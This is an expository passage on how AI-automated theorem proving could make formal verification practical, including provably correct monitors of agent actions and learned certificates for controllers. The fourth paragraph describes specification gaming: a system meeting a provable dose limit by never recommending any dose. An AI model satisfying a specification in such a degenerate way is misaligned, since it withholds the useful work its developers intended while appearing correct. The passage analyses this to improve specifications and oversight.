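AI is removing one of the main obstacles to formal verification, the expert labour of writing proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro reported in 2023 that a system could prove 82.6 percent of a set of Metamath theorems without help. In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at doctoral level by 2026. Ammann reported in 2025 that the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of formally stated mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 percent within a year. Proof writing suits AI because the checker rejects every mistake, so a model can make many attempts without needing to be trusted. The search also gets much easier if the model can divide the problem. If the number of candidate proofs doubles with each step, a 40-step proof has about a trillion candidates, while two separate 20-step proofs have about 2 million in total.

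The effort of proof should fall most for ordinary programs, such as the monitors that check an agent's actions. Ammann says the effort of proving things about software has historically scaled poorly with the software's size, and expects AI to change this, but gives no figures for how much the effort has fallen. If it falls far enough, a hospital could have a separate monitor for each of its policies, each with its own proof.

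AI will help less directly with proofs about neural networks. When a verifier fails on a network, it is often because the property is false or the proof would need too many cases, not because of a shortage of labour. AI can still help by finding a better kind of proof. In the drug example, the number 4 works as a certificate. Finding it takes some thought, but one line is enough to check that a single dose cannot raise the amount from below 4 to above 4, and that check covers endless sequences of doses. For a complicated controller, the certificate is a function instead of a number, and a neural network can learn it. Ammann's programme plans to use such certificates for systems like power grids. Nobody has an equally simple certificate for the safety of a conversation.

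As proving becomes automatic, mistakes in specifications matter more because, as Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". If developers ask an AI to write a program that provably never recommends more than 4 grams of paracetamol, the easiest solution is a program that never recommends any, and its proof would be valid. Other requirements are hard to write down. Another commenter on Dickson's essay asks how a specification could exclude a series of ordinary-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The requirement that a reply must not harm an unknown reader is hard to specify for the same reason.

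A model could help here too, by looking for replies that satisfy the dose rule but that a doctor would reject, such as advice to take 4 grams a day despite liver disease. Each such reply reveals a missing condition, and developers can add it and rerun the proof with little extra work. Ammann's programme funds tools that find hidden assumptions and counterexamples in this way, so that people can review a specification before they rely on it. But the doctor still has to recognise that the reply is harmful, and both the model and the doctor can miss cases. Doctors may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The programme leaves that question to the people affected, since a proof can only show that a system stays within a level of risk that people have chosen.
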